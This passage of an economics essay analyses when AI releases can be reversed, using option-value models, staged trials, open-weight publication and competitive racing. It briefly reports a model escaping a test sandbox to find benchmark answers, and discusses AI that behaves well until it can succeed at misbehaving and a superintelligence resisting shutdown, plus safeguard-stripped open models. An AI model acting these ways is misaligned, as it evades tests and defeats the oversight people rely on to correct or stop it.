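At a probability of 0.30, a society that can't reverse adoption should adopt 59% if it learns by use and nothing if it learns in the lab, although the technology is equally dangerous in both cases. So Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn, rather than about the value of caution.

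In the published version of the paper, Gans (2025) describes the case for faster adoption as stronger when adoption is potentially reversible. In this example, if adoption is irreversible, learning by use justifies more adoption only when the probability of harm is between about 0.33 and 0.37, and justifies less when it is between about 0.21 and 0.33.

### How large does a trial have to be?

Fisher and Hanemann's second question was how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, whereas Gans assumes that the chance of finding out rises in proportion to use. The difference matters in the release example, where releasing the system to everyone now was worth 26 and waiting for independent information was worth 36.

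Suppose no information arrives unless the company releases the system, but it can release to a share s of users first. It gets 10s immediately. If the news is good, it extends the release to everyone and gains 60. If the news is bad, it stops there, and the damage is 50s. When any release reveals the truth, the plan is worth

10s + 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50s = 36 − 10s.

The smallest informative trial is therefore best. A trial with 1% of users is worth 35.9, nearly as much as learning without releasing anything. If it takes 10% of users to reveal the truth, the best trial is worth 35. Even a trial that needed 90% of users would be worth 27, slightly more than a full release. In this example, needing to use the system to learn about it is a reason to run a trial, but not to release the system to everyone.

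A larger first release is best if information comes more slowly. Suppose the probability of learning the truth equals s, and the company will extend the release if it learns nothing, since the average later effect is still +16. The plan is then worth 16 + 30s − 20s², which is highest when the company first releases to 75% of users. At that size, the plan is worth 27.25, only slightly more than the 26 from releasing to everyone at once.

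Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider cases in between, where the first users reveal more than later ones. They ask how many people should take part in a beta test, a release to a limited group. The best number depends on the ratio of the information's value to the expected cost per tester. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of testers, halving this ratio cuts the best number to a quarter, unless the ratio is high enough to justify testing until the answer is certain. The developer overestimates the ratio because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and tends to be optimistic, so it tests on too many people or skips the test and releases to everyone.

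Taxing the developer for the harm doesn't fully solve this problem, because an optimistic developer underestimates the tax it is likely to owe, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited test, and then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release.

A trial is useful only if the company can keep it small. A company can offer a hosted model to 1% of its customers, but it can't limit published weights to 1% of the public, because any of those people could pass on a copy. Giving vetted researchers access under contract is safer, but the company learns only how those researchers use the model, and they are unlikely to behave like the people a public release would attract. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the later period has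 no weight, so a trial has no value. That is about right when the company can't contain the trial, but too pessimistic otherwise.

### Pilots inside companies

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company adopting AI for its own work faces a similar choice. It can deploy the AI, run a pilot or wait. Whichever it chooses, it will find out how good the next generation of AI is, so this learning is independent of its choice. But it can only learn to use AI, for example by preparing its data and training its staff, by trying it.

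The value of deploying now depends on how much the company's system can benefit from later AI improvements without another expensive installation. In one example, AI quality is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8.

| Share of later improvement the installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The pilot costs 0.12 and would be better than waiting at any cost up to about 0.22. But if the company can easily replace the AI model inside its system, it should skip the pilot and deploy fully. Faster progress in AI can make a pilot more attractive compared with full deployment, because the company's new skills will be worth more with better models, while a rigid system will soon be out of date.

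A company needs to learn something from a pilot project that it can use later. It may learn almost nothing of lasting value from a polished demonstration built around one model's current features. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends that a company decide in advance which results would lead it to deploy fully and which would lead it to stop.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the author works for a firm that invests in AI companies. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A bank can learn from a pilot whether its staff work faster with AI, but the pilot isn't designed to show what happens when every bank uses the same system.

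### What can people learn without full adoption?

Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". His examples include cybersecurity and biology. This is a strong claim of dependent learning, and it is more plausible for some harms than for others.

Tests before release work best when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory as inside it. Gans cites drugs and building codes as areas where people already rely on advance testing. Without releasing an AI model to millions of people, experts can test whether it will give instructions for making a dangerous pathogen or can break into a copy of a company's network. They may miss some abilities, but that is a reason for better tests as well as for a trial.

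Limited use can reveal how a system performs in real work and what its users try to do with it. Field experiments cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* found large productivity gains in some tasks, but people did worse when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Limited releases can also show how a system might endanger the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe its purpose as learning about potential risks before wider deployment. They add that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that companies would limit a release for that reason. This one case doesn't prove that limited releases find the important dangers, but it is evidence that companies don't have to choose between full release and ignorance.

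Other harms come from how people and institutions respond to AI, and these are much harder to test for. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Gans notes that generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but might also give them personal tuition that helps them in the longer term. A short trial would mostly pick up the immediate effect. Similarly, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour later.

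Effects on employment may show up only after wide adoption. The American Enterprise Institute's *Learning by Doing* (2025) reports a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that since 2022, employment growth among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI lagged 13% behind their peers' in less exposed fields. Experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or gained. A trial at one company couldn't have shown this, because young people it didn't hire could have found similar jobs elsewhere. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, and it took about three years of widespread use to produce, a long time for someone who left university in 2022.

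Some harms might not be visible even then. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which workers become skilled through practice and AI learns from records of their work. Using AI makes workers more productive now but may slow the growth of their skills. It also lowers the quality of the data that AI learns from, and because this harm doesn't fall on the individual workers who cause it, they use AI too much. The economy can split into a highly skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. The result is theoretical, but it suggests a limit to what trials can reveal. An office that tried AI for six months would record the productivity gain while still relying on skills and data that people had built up without AI.

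Even for these harms, partial adoption can provide information. A country that adopts AI in its schools later than its neighbours can learn from their results, so learning that is dependent for the world as a whole is independent for that country. But each country then has a reason to let others go first, and if they all wait, none of them learns anything. Gans (2024), writing for a general audience in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments, rather than a pause in development, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. A government could run such an experiment in the schools of a few districts for several years. The effects of misinformation would be harder to isolate because it crosses district boundaries.

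### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

Learning by use protects people only if the harm they suffer while learning is smaller than the harm they avoid afterwards. In the release example, a trial is valuable because releasing to 1% of users does only 1% of the damage in the bad case. Suppose instead that the damage is the same at any scale, as it might be if a single copy of a system could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. If that damage is H, a release at scale s is worth

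36 + 10s − 0.4H.

The company still learns the truth from the trial, but can no longer use it to avoid any of the damage. When H is 50, the smallest trial is worth 16 and a full release is worth 26, so running a trial first is worse than releasing to everyone. When H is 200, even a full release is worth −34, and the company shouldn't run a trial of any size.

If researchers can discover the danger without releasing the system, waiting for their findings is worth 36 however large H is. When H is 50, the company should pay at most 10 for that research, as in the original example. When H is 200, the best alternative is not to release, which is worth nothing, so the research is worth 36. If people can't safely learn about a danger through use, they therefore have a reason to spend more on learning about it in other ways.

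A good safety record is also weaker evidence against this kind of danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster would arrive at a constant rate, and under their assumptions the probability of the danger is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. If a catastrophe becomes possible only once AI reaches some level of ability, safe years with weaker systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

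Experience is more useful if small accidents happen before large ones. If a model helps amateurs carry out minor cyberattacks, its developer may have time to strengthen its safeguards before a later model can help with major ones. But an AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to succeed at behaving badly would give no such warning, because small trials of it would look successful.

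Gans's argument was not designed for these cases. The paper is mainly about harms similar to those people feared from earlier information technology, such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and it attributes most worries about catastrophe to a more general kind of AI than existed when Gans wrote it. The summary in Economic Policy goes further, arguing that when adoption is irreversible, people should look for more reliable ways to learn in the lab, but that if there are none, then depending on how worried they are, "you may just have to take a risk on AI". But if neither use nor research can provide the information in time, people can only compare expected benefits and harms in the ordinary way. That comparison favours taking the risk if H is 50 and declining it if H is 200.

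## Which AI choices cannot be undone?

People who can learn about an AI system only by using it need to know which uses they could stop if they found problems. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave managers a rule for sorting decisions this way in the company's 2015 letter to shareholders. He called a decision a one-way door if it was consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible. A company should make these decisions slowly, after a lot of consultation, and make the rest, which he called two-way doors, much faster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*.

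Bezos was mainly warning against too much caution. As companies grow, they tend to use the slow process for most decisions, including many they could easily reverse. Business Insider quotes him as saying that this leads to "slowness, unthoughtful risk aversion, failure to experiment sufficiently", and so to less invention. In Amazon's 2024 letter, his successor, Andy Jassy, repeats the rule and adds that the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors. But the rule is easy to stretch. Gupta (2017), drawing career advice from the letters, put the passage under the heading "Any decision can be undone", which would mean there are no one-way doors.

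Bezos added in the 2016 letter that companies should probably make most decisions with about 70% of the information they wish they had, because waiting for 90% usually makes them slow. He argued that a company that quickly notices and corrects its mistakes may lose little by being wrong but is sure to lose a lot by being slow.

That reason doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can correct. In the release example, where the company couldn't withdraw its system, waiting for a test was better only if the test was right at least about 82% of the time. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −50, about 61% would be enough. This suggests that no single percentage can suit every decision, although a test's accuracy isn't the same as the share of the information one would like to have.

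Bezos's rule is management advice and has no formal derivation. Option theory gives it some support, because a company that takes an irreversible step can no longer use what it learns later to change that decision. But in the theory, the value of waiting also depends on what is lost by waiting and whether anyone will learn anything in the meantime, and the rule includes neither factor. For example, a board that spends six months in consultation benefits only if somebody finds a fact that could change the decision.

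### How expensive does reversal have to be?

The rule sorts decisions into two kinds of door, but the cost of reversing them varies continuously. If the company in the release example can pay c to withdraw its system after bad news, releasing now is worth 46 − 0.4c. As before, this beats the 36 from waiting when c is below 25. Releasing now is better by 6 if c is 10 and worse by 6 if c is 40. If c is above 50, withdrawing the system costs more than the damage, so the company will leave it in place. The release is then effectively irreversible and again worth 26.

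The limit of 25 is specific to this example. In general, if g is the immediate gain and q is the probability of bad news, releasing now is better when c is below g/q. With a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of bad news, the limit rises to 100. That is more than the full damage of 50, so the company should release even if it can never withdraw. With an 80% chance of bad news, the limit falls to 12.5. Whether a release is reversible enough therefore depends on g and q as well as c.

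Harm done before the withdrawal belongs in c, and it may be the largest part. Suppose that in the bad case the system does 5 of damage a month, and that refunds and repairs to customers' products cost another 5 when the company switches it off. If the company takes m months to notice the problem and act, c is 5 + 5m, so it should release now only if it can notice and act within four months. If it needs six months, c is 35 and it should wait, even though switching the system off takes only an afternoon. Costs to customers and bystanders also count, so a company that adds up only its own costs will overestimate how many of its decisions are reversible.

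The company might also fail to notice the problem at all. If withdrawal costs 10 and succeeds with probability d, and otherwise the full damage of 50 occurs, releasing now is worth 26 + 16d. That beats waiting only when d is above 62.5%, so the company needs good monitoring as well as a way to withdraw.

### Sorting eight AI choices

The table below ranks AI choices roughly by reversal cost. "Time available" means the time people have to act before reversal stops helping.

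| Choice | Reversal cost | Time available | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model from company computers | Usually low | Often weeks or months | The company, or a regulator |
| Training a model without releasing it | Low if the model stays contained (disputed) | Until theft, escape or release | The company |
| Adopting AI in schools or public services | Moderate, rising with use (disputed) | Years | The authority that runs the service |
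| Giving AI systems legal rights | Moderate in law, perhaps high in practice (disputed) | Years | Legislatures and courts |
| Handing military or political authority to AI | Low to prohibitive, depending on the terms (disputed) | Seconds in battle, years in an office | Whoever keeps the power to revoke it |
| Publishing a model's weights | Prohibitive | Until the first downloads | Nobody |
| Publishing dangerous knowledge | Prohibitive | Until the first readers copy it | Nobody |
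| Building superintelligence | Unknown, possibly infinite (disputed) | Possibly none | Possibly nobody |

The evidence about what can be undone is best for services that a company runs itself and for published weights, because companies have plenty of experience with both. The judgments about legal rights and superintelligence rest on argument alone.

### Services that a company can stop

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example of a reversible AI service, one that can be stopped when something goes wrong. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, and the company then stopped its driverless freeway rides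 in every city (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Waymo operates the fleet and the state controls its permits, so either could end the rides at once. The company also kept the parts of the service that seemed safe enough. Its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep learning at lower risk.

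The reversal cost was low this time because, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. If a car had killed a road worker inside the closure, that death would have been part of c, and suspending the service afterwards would not have undone it. This was the second suspension of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Being able to suspend a service easily gives a company another chance to fix the problem, but it doesn't ensure that the fix will work.

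Stopping the freeway rides could also do harm if passengers switch to more dangerous cars. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but that figure covers all its driving, so it doesn't show how safe the freeway rides were. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also points out that the cars and software keep changing, and may now differ from those that drove many of those miles. Systems that companies can easily correct have this drawback because each correction makes past experience a little less relevant.

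Companies that host AI models change them often too. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) explains the timing of these changes as a choice between two real options. Only the company can see the state of its product, which Buhai represents as one number that drifts and fluctuates at random. The company can issue a patch, such as a small retraining or a price change, which is cheap and easy to reverse. Or it can make a pivot, such as moving to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

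Because each change has a fixed cost, the company does best to leave the product alone most of the time, much as a shop waits until its shelves are nearly empty before restocking. It issues a patch when the number falls to a lower limit and pivots when the number reaches an upper one. Each kind of change resets the number to its own target. The result is long quiet periods broken by patches and an occasional pivot, the pattern Buhai observes at the large AI companies. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, within a limit set by switching costs when a new owner takes over, but it doesn't affect patches that the new owner could easily reverse.

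The company in the model also chooses how often to publish results about performance and safety, and its best strategy is to stop publishing briefly just before a major change. Buhai proposes checking this against release notes and published evaluations, which should become less frequent before such a change and then appear in quick succession. If the prediction is right, outsiders learn least just before the company's least reversible changes, when Bezos's rule requires the most consultation.

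Buhai's reversal costs fall on the company and its investors, whereas most of the costs in the table also fall on the public. Replacing a hosted service's base model is also far easier to reverse than publishing weights, as long as the company has kept the old model and can restore it.

### The disputed placements

Deleting an unreleased model doesn't fully undo the decision to train it, because somebody could steal the weights first and the company's engineers would still know how to make more. Capable models also don't always stay where testers put them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. K3 was looking for answers to a test, so the incident is weak evidence that a model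 would try to escape for good. It is better evidence that a company's intention not to release a model doesn't reliably limit where the model can act.

Schools and public services can cancel a contract at the end of a year, and early on this may cost little more than the licence fee. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of secondary schools that can't stop using language models describes a later stage, after dependence has built up through use, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A ministry that wants to keep the choice reversible has to keep updating its estimate of what reversal would cost, because the cost grows and a figure from the pilot stage will soon be out of date.

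Legal rights for AI systems are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A legislature could let AI systems own property or forbid companies to delete them, and a later legislature could repeal the law. But by then the systems might hold property and contracts that courts would have to unwind, and they or their owners might pay lawyers to resist. People also disagree about whether repeal would correct a mistake or take away something the systems were owed, which depends on whether AI systems have interests. Refusing rights could also cause irreversible harm if these systems can suffer. Storing a retired model's weights is a reasonable precaution on both views, because the company can then run the model again, and storage costs little.

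Whether military or political authority given to an AI system can be withdrawn depends more on the terms on which it was given than on the task. An army that lets software choose targets can withdraw that power after a battle, but it cannot undo a missile strike on a hospital. The strike can be stopped only while a human officer still has time to cancel it. A minister who follows an AI system's advice on every budget can stop following it, and voters can remove the minister. If a constitution gave an AI system a veto over its own removal, people would need the system's consent to reverse that choice. Those who consider AI authority reversible usually have advisory arrangements like the minister's in mind, while those who consider it permanent fear a gradual slide from such arrangements into ones like the veto.

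Publishing dangerous knowledge, like publishing model weights, can't be undone, because a journal that withdraws an article can't remove it from readers' memories or hard drives. People can sometimes make published knowledge less dangerous over time, even though they can't undo its publication. Details of a software flaw, for example, are much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the fix, but a method for making a pathogen more contagious may stay dangerous for decades.

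For superintelligence, the dispute is about whether people could still switch the system off after building it. Bostrom's proposal to build quickly and then pause before deployment assumes that they could. Building the system would then be a large case of training without release, and deployment would be the irreversible step. If a superintelligence could prevent its own shutdown, building it would itself be irreversible, and c would include everything that people stood to lose. Nobody can test this with weaker systems alone, because they may lack the ability to resist shutdown. The release example suggests that if the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance that withdrawal fails is a reason to wait.

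### Why nobody can recall published weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research group, says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Websites can remove their own copies of a model's weights, but they can't remove the copies that people have downloaded and can pass on indefinitely.

A developer that publishes a model cannot recall it. The developer is also much less able to watch for misuse, block users or strengthen safeguards than it would be with a hosted service, as Baptista (2026) notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

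The safeguards inside the published model are also easy to bypass or remove. Users can get around them with cleverly written requests, or cheaply fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already offers thousands of versions from which somebody has deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of these are based on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in 2025. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

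Licences do little to control how people use open-weight models after release. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. A developer can sue over a breach only if it can identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them.

Some people can use a published model more easily than others. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and running a model that large takes far more computing power than an ordinary computer has. Companies that rent out large computers could therefore slow some users down by refusing to host a dangerous model. They couldn't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group that has its own computers, and smaller models can run on cheaper machines.

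### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe, rather than choose between "open" and "closed". Most models could still be fully public. If a model is above some threshold of danger but has clear scientific value, developers could let only verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patients' data. Others could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

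These tiers differ in how well they preserve the option to reverse a release. A developer can close a sandbox in a day. Verified download is riskier, because one careless or dishonest researcher could publish the model. Medical databases can also leak, but a leaked model can do new work for whoever obtains it, such as writing software. Verification makes a leak less likely and easier to trace, which may be enough for a moderately dangerous model. For a very dangerous one, the developer should probably treat verified download as carrying a small chance of irreversible release.

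Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, because each developer now decides alone. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models people could already use. Petropoulos and colleagues call this approach sensible but criticise the standard because it changes as new models are released. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

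OpenAI's test suited an irreversible step because it looked at what others might make of the model later. The standard is more troubling, because if each developer asks only whether its model is more dangerous than those already available, every release makes the next one look harmless. Each company may be right that its own release adds little, while the releases together amount to a large irreversible step that nobody decided to take.

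Developers might also make the weights safer. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, encryption that would allow changes only with a key, and "unlearning", which erases dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If these methods worked, they would reduce the damage in the bad case, but they wouldn't make the release easier to reverse. They are at an early stage, and Özcan and colleagues note doubts about whether unlearning would hold if someone tried to teach the model the knowledge again.

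### The case against withholding

Ben Brooks argues the other side in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He accepts that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model whose dangers come to light after release, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He thinks powerful open models should be legal by default, and governments should restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Many such measures work outside the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying.

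Withholding also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to underestimate. If only closed models are any good, schools, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few large companies, on terms they can't inspect or change. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Brooks rightly cites these numbers as evidence of useful experiments, but they also show how far copies spread beyond the original developer's control.

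Some users value a release of model weights mainly because it is permanent. A company that hosts a model can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut off a customer. Brooks's AI Frontiers essay calls such a company's promises of privacy and access "parchment guarantees", while a user who has the weights has a technical guarantee. Even a well-meaning company may lack the capacity to serve new customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model.

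Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's option to withhold them and gives everyone else the option to keep using the model. A clinic that stores a copy can go on using it whatever happens to the developer. Waiting lets the developer publish next year instead, which is the usual argument for it, but the clinic can't rely on the developer choosing to do so. An analyst who counts only the developer's flexibility will therefore undervalue release. The comparison should count users' lasting access as a gain and criminals' lasting access as a loss.

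Brooks's standard of proof suits irreversible releases less well than other uses of AI, because it depends on how strong the evidence of harm is today, whereas option value depends on what people may discover soon. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. By October 2026, a model whose weights were about to become public could exploit about four in five of the software flaws in its developer's own test. A judgement that the evidence is thin needs rechecking for each new model, but a developer that has already published the weights can't withdraw them if the evidence turns out to be strong.

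On the other side, Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. This is a reasonable argument for testing first but a poor one for withholding indefinitely, since no amount of good experience could refute it. Option value supports a delay while somebody is running tests that could change the decision. Brooks's own proposals come close to this. They include outside evaluations before release, sharing the findings with government institutes, and a documented decision that considers the foreseeable risks.

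### Reducing harm before an irreversible release

Moonshot, for example, used its last chance to act on its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, traces the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training exercises. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

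It then compared a version trained with the security material to one trained without it. Each model received the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. Each had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security material | 90.5% |
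| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, and that seems right. In the release example, reducing the bad outcome by a tenth, from −50 to −45, would lower the expected loss from 20 to 18, still well above the gain of 10 from releasing now. The developer would have to halve the damage to justify releasing now. Success on a test isn't proportional to harm, so we can't use these numbers to judge whether Moonshot should have waited, but the example shows that a precaution can reduce harm without reducing it enough to justify immediate release.

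Removing the material probably does more than teaching the model to refuse. When British and American government testers tried the predecessor, K3, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Users of an open model can also remove its refusals, but they would have to teach it any skills it never learned. Someone with the weights and a collection of hacking exercises could try to do that and so undo the precaution, and Moonshot cannot take back the release.

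Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would advance what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI used the same relative standard for gpt-oss. The weakness of this standard is that it permits increasingly dangerous open models as the best closed models improve.

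One advantage is that the world sees each level of ability first in models that companies can still switch off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this period for each major open-weight model by counting the days from when a closed model first matched its score on a general index to when the open model's weights were published.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at publication |
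|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

During those two to six months, researchers can study a hosted model of about the same general ability and warn the people developing open models. That might be long enough to discover that models can find a new kind of software flaw, but it is much too short to detect effects on education or employment. The measure covers general ability, so an open model could be months behind overall and still match the best models in one dangerous skill.

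Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately as a hosted service and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Moonshot published them that day, so it had 12 days in which it could have watched how customers used the model and still changed its mind. A short hosted period like this is an easy way to learn, but Moonshot had already announced the publication date, so cancelling would have meant breaking a public promise. Another developer could keep more freedom to change its mind by announcing the hosted service first and setting a date for the weights only after looking at the results.

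### Two ways to misjudge a door

Bezos's rule depends on knowing whether a decision can be reversed, and a company can misjudge this in either direction. It may mistake an irreversible decision for a reversible one. For example, it might release a hosted model, confident that it could switch the model off, and find that rivals had already used the model's answers to train imitations. Or it may spend months consulting on a decision it could have reversed in a day.

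Suppose the company in the release example thinks it can withdraw the system for 10, when it can't withdraw it at all. It releases the system and gets 26 on average, which is 10 less than the 36 it would get by waiting. If it instead thinks it can't withdraw the system when it could for 10, it waits and gets 36 instead of 42, a loss of 6. With these numbers the two mistakes are about equally bad, so neither justifies a general bias towards speed or caution.

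If the bad outcome is −500, an irreversible release has an expected value of 46 − 0.4 × 500 = −154, which is 190 less than waiting. A needless delay still lowers the expected value by only 6. The company should therefore wait unless it is about 97% sure that it could withdraw the system. The threshold was 62.5% when the bad outcome was −50.

Delaying a reversible decision is the smaller mistake, but it can happen far more often, so treating every decision as irreversible isn't always better. Suppose a company faces 100 such decisions and only one is irreversible. If it delays all of them, it loses 99 × 6 = 594 to avoid an expected loss of 190, and Bezos's complaint about large companies is justified. If the bad outcome is −5,000, the expected loss it avoids is 1,990, and delaying all 100 is better than delaying none.

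In both cases the company would do better to find the one irreversible decision and delay only that. Knowing which decision it is would be worth up to 190 in the first case and up to 594 in the second, the amounts the company's best blanket policy loses. Amazon's experience suggests that large organisations have unnecessary delays. When Jassy asked staff for examples of needless bureaucracy, he received almost 1,000 emails, and Amazon had made more than 375 changes by the time of the 2024 letter. Those complaints concerned all kinds of procedure, so we can't tell from them how many reversible decisions Amazon had delayed. An AI company could look for the opposite mistake, treating an irreversible decision as reversible, by practising a withdrawal before it needs one. For example, it could switch a system off for a day and count what breaks.

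## Is waiting worth anything when a rival will act?

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a single planner decides whether to develop a wilderness, and nobody else can build on it while the planner waits. Henry's 1974 models also have a single decision-maker. An AI company usually has competitors building something similar, and the option the company keeps open by waiting is worth less if those competitors can destroy it.

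Suppose that in the release example a rival may release the same system during the wait, with probability h. If that happens, the company has given up the immediate gain of 10 and has to live with the later effects anyway, which average 16. If the rival does nothing, waiting is still worth 36. Altogether, waiting is worth

36(1 − h) + 16h = 36 − 20h,

which beats the 26 from releasing now only when h is below one half.

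Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Waiting avoids the expected loss of 20 only if the rival also waits, so the company should compare the immediate gain of 10 with 20(1 − h). If the bad case is −100 instead of −50, the expected loss is 40 and waiting is better whenever h is below 75%. If the bad case is −500, the limit is 95%. So a greater danger can justify waiting even when a rival is quite likely to act. But if the rival is certain to release, waiting is worse by 10, however large the possible loss.

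This calculation treats the rival's action as a random event, which, as the survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* notes, doesn't explain why competitors act when they do. The rival is probably making the same calculation about the company. Suppose each earns 10 from its own customers if both release now, and the second release adds no further harm. The company's payoffs are then as follows.

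| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 36 | 16 |
| Company releases now | 26 | 26 |

If each company expects the other to wait, both wait. If each expects the other to release, both release, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had waited. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone.

### Racing to be first

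Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found that when two companies compete to adopt a technology, the threat of pre-emption leaves the leader no better off than the follower. This can happen with the investment that costs 100 and that a company without rivals should make only once it is worth 200. Suppose two companies can make it and the first to invest takes everything. If one plans to invest at 200, the other can invest at 199 and gain 99. The first company then does better to invest at 198, and so on down to 100, where investing brings no gain and neither company loses by coming second. Competition has then removed the value of waiting, and the ordinary NPV rule applies again.

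Competition doesn't always have this effect. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both companies can adopt late, which is best for them jointly, without either having a reason to go early.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, explains why rivals might hold back. Two companies can each start research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Discoveries come at random, so the company that starts first has an advantage only until the other joins, after which they are equally likely to succeed. Once one company starts, the other could lose the patent at any time, which makes its option to wait less valuable, so it joins sooner. Starting first therefore sets off a race that the leader might have preferred to postpone. Depending on the strength of the first-mover advantage and other conditions, either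 one company starts early or both wait longer than a company without rivals would. Weeds compares the waiting to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

Rivals may also wait because following is cheaper. In earlier work by Fudenberg and Tirole and by Steven Grenadier, competition to enter a market erodes the value of waiting. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) extend that work in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* by giving the second company to enter lower costs, and find that this delays entry significantly. An AI company that can copy a published method, or train on answers from a rival's model, may have a similar cost advantage.

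### A catastrophe that both sides share

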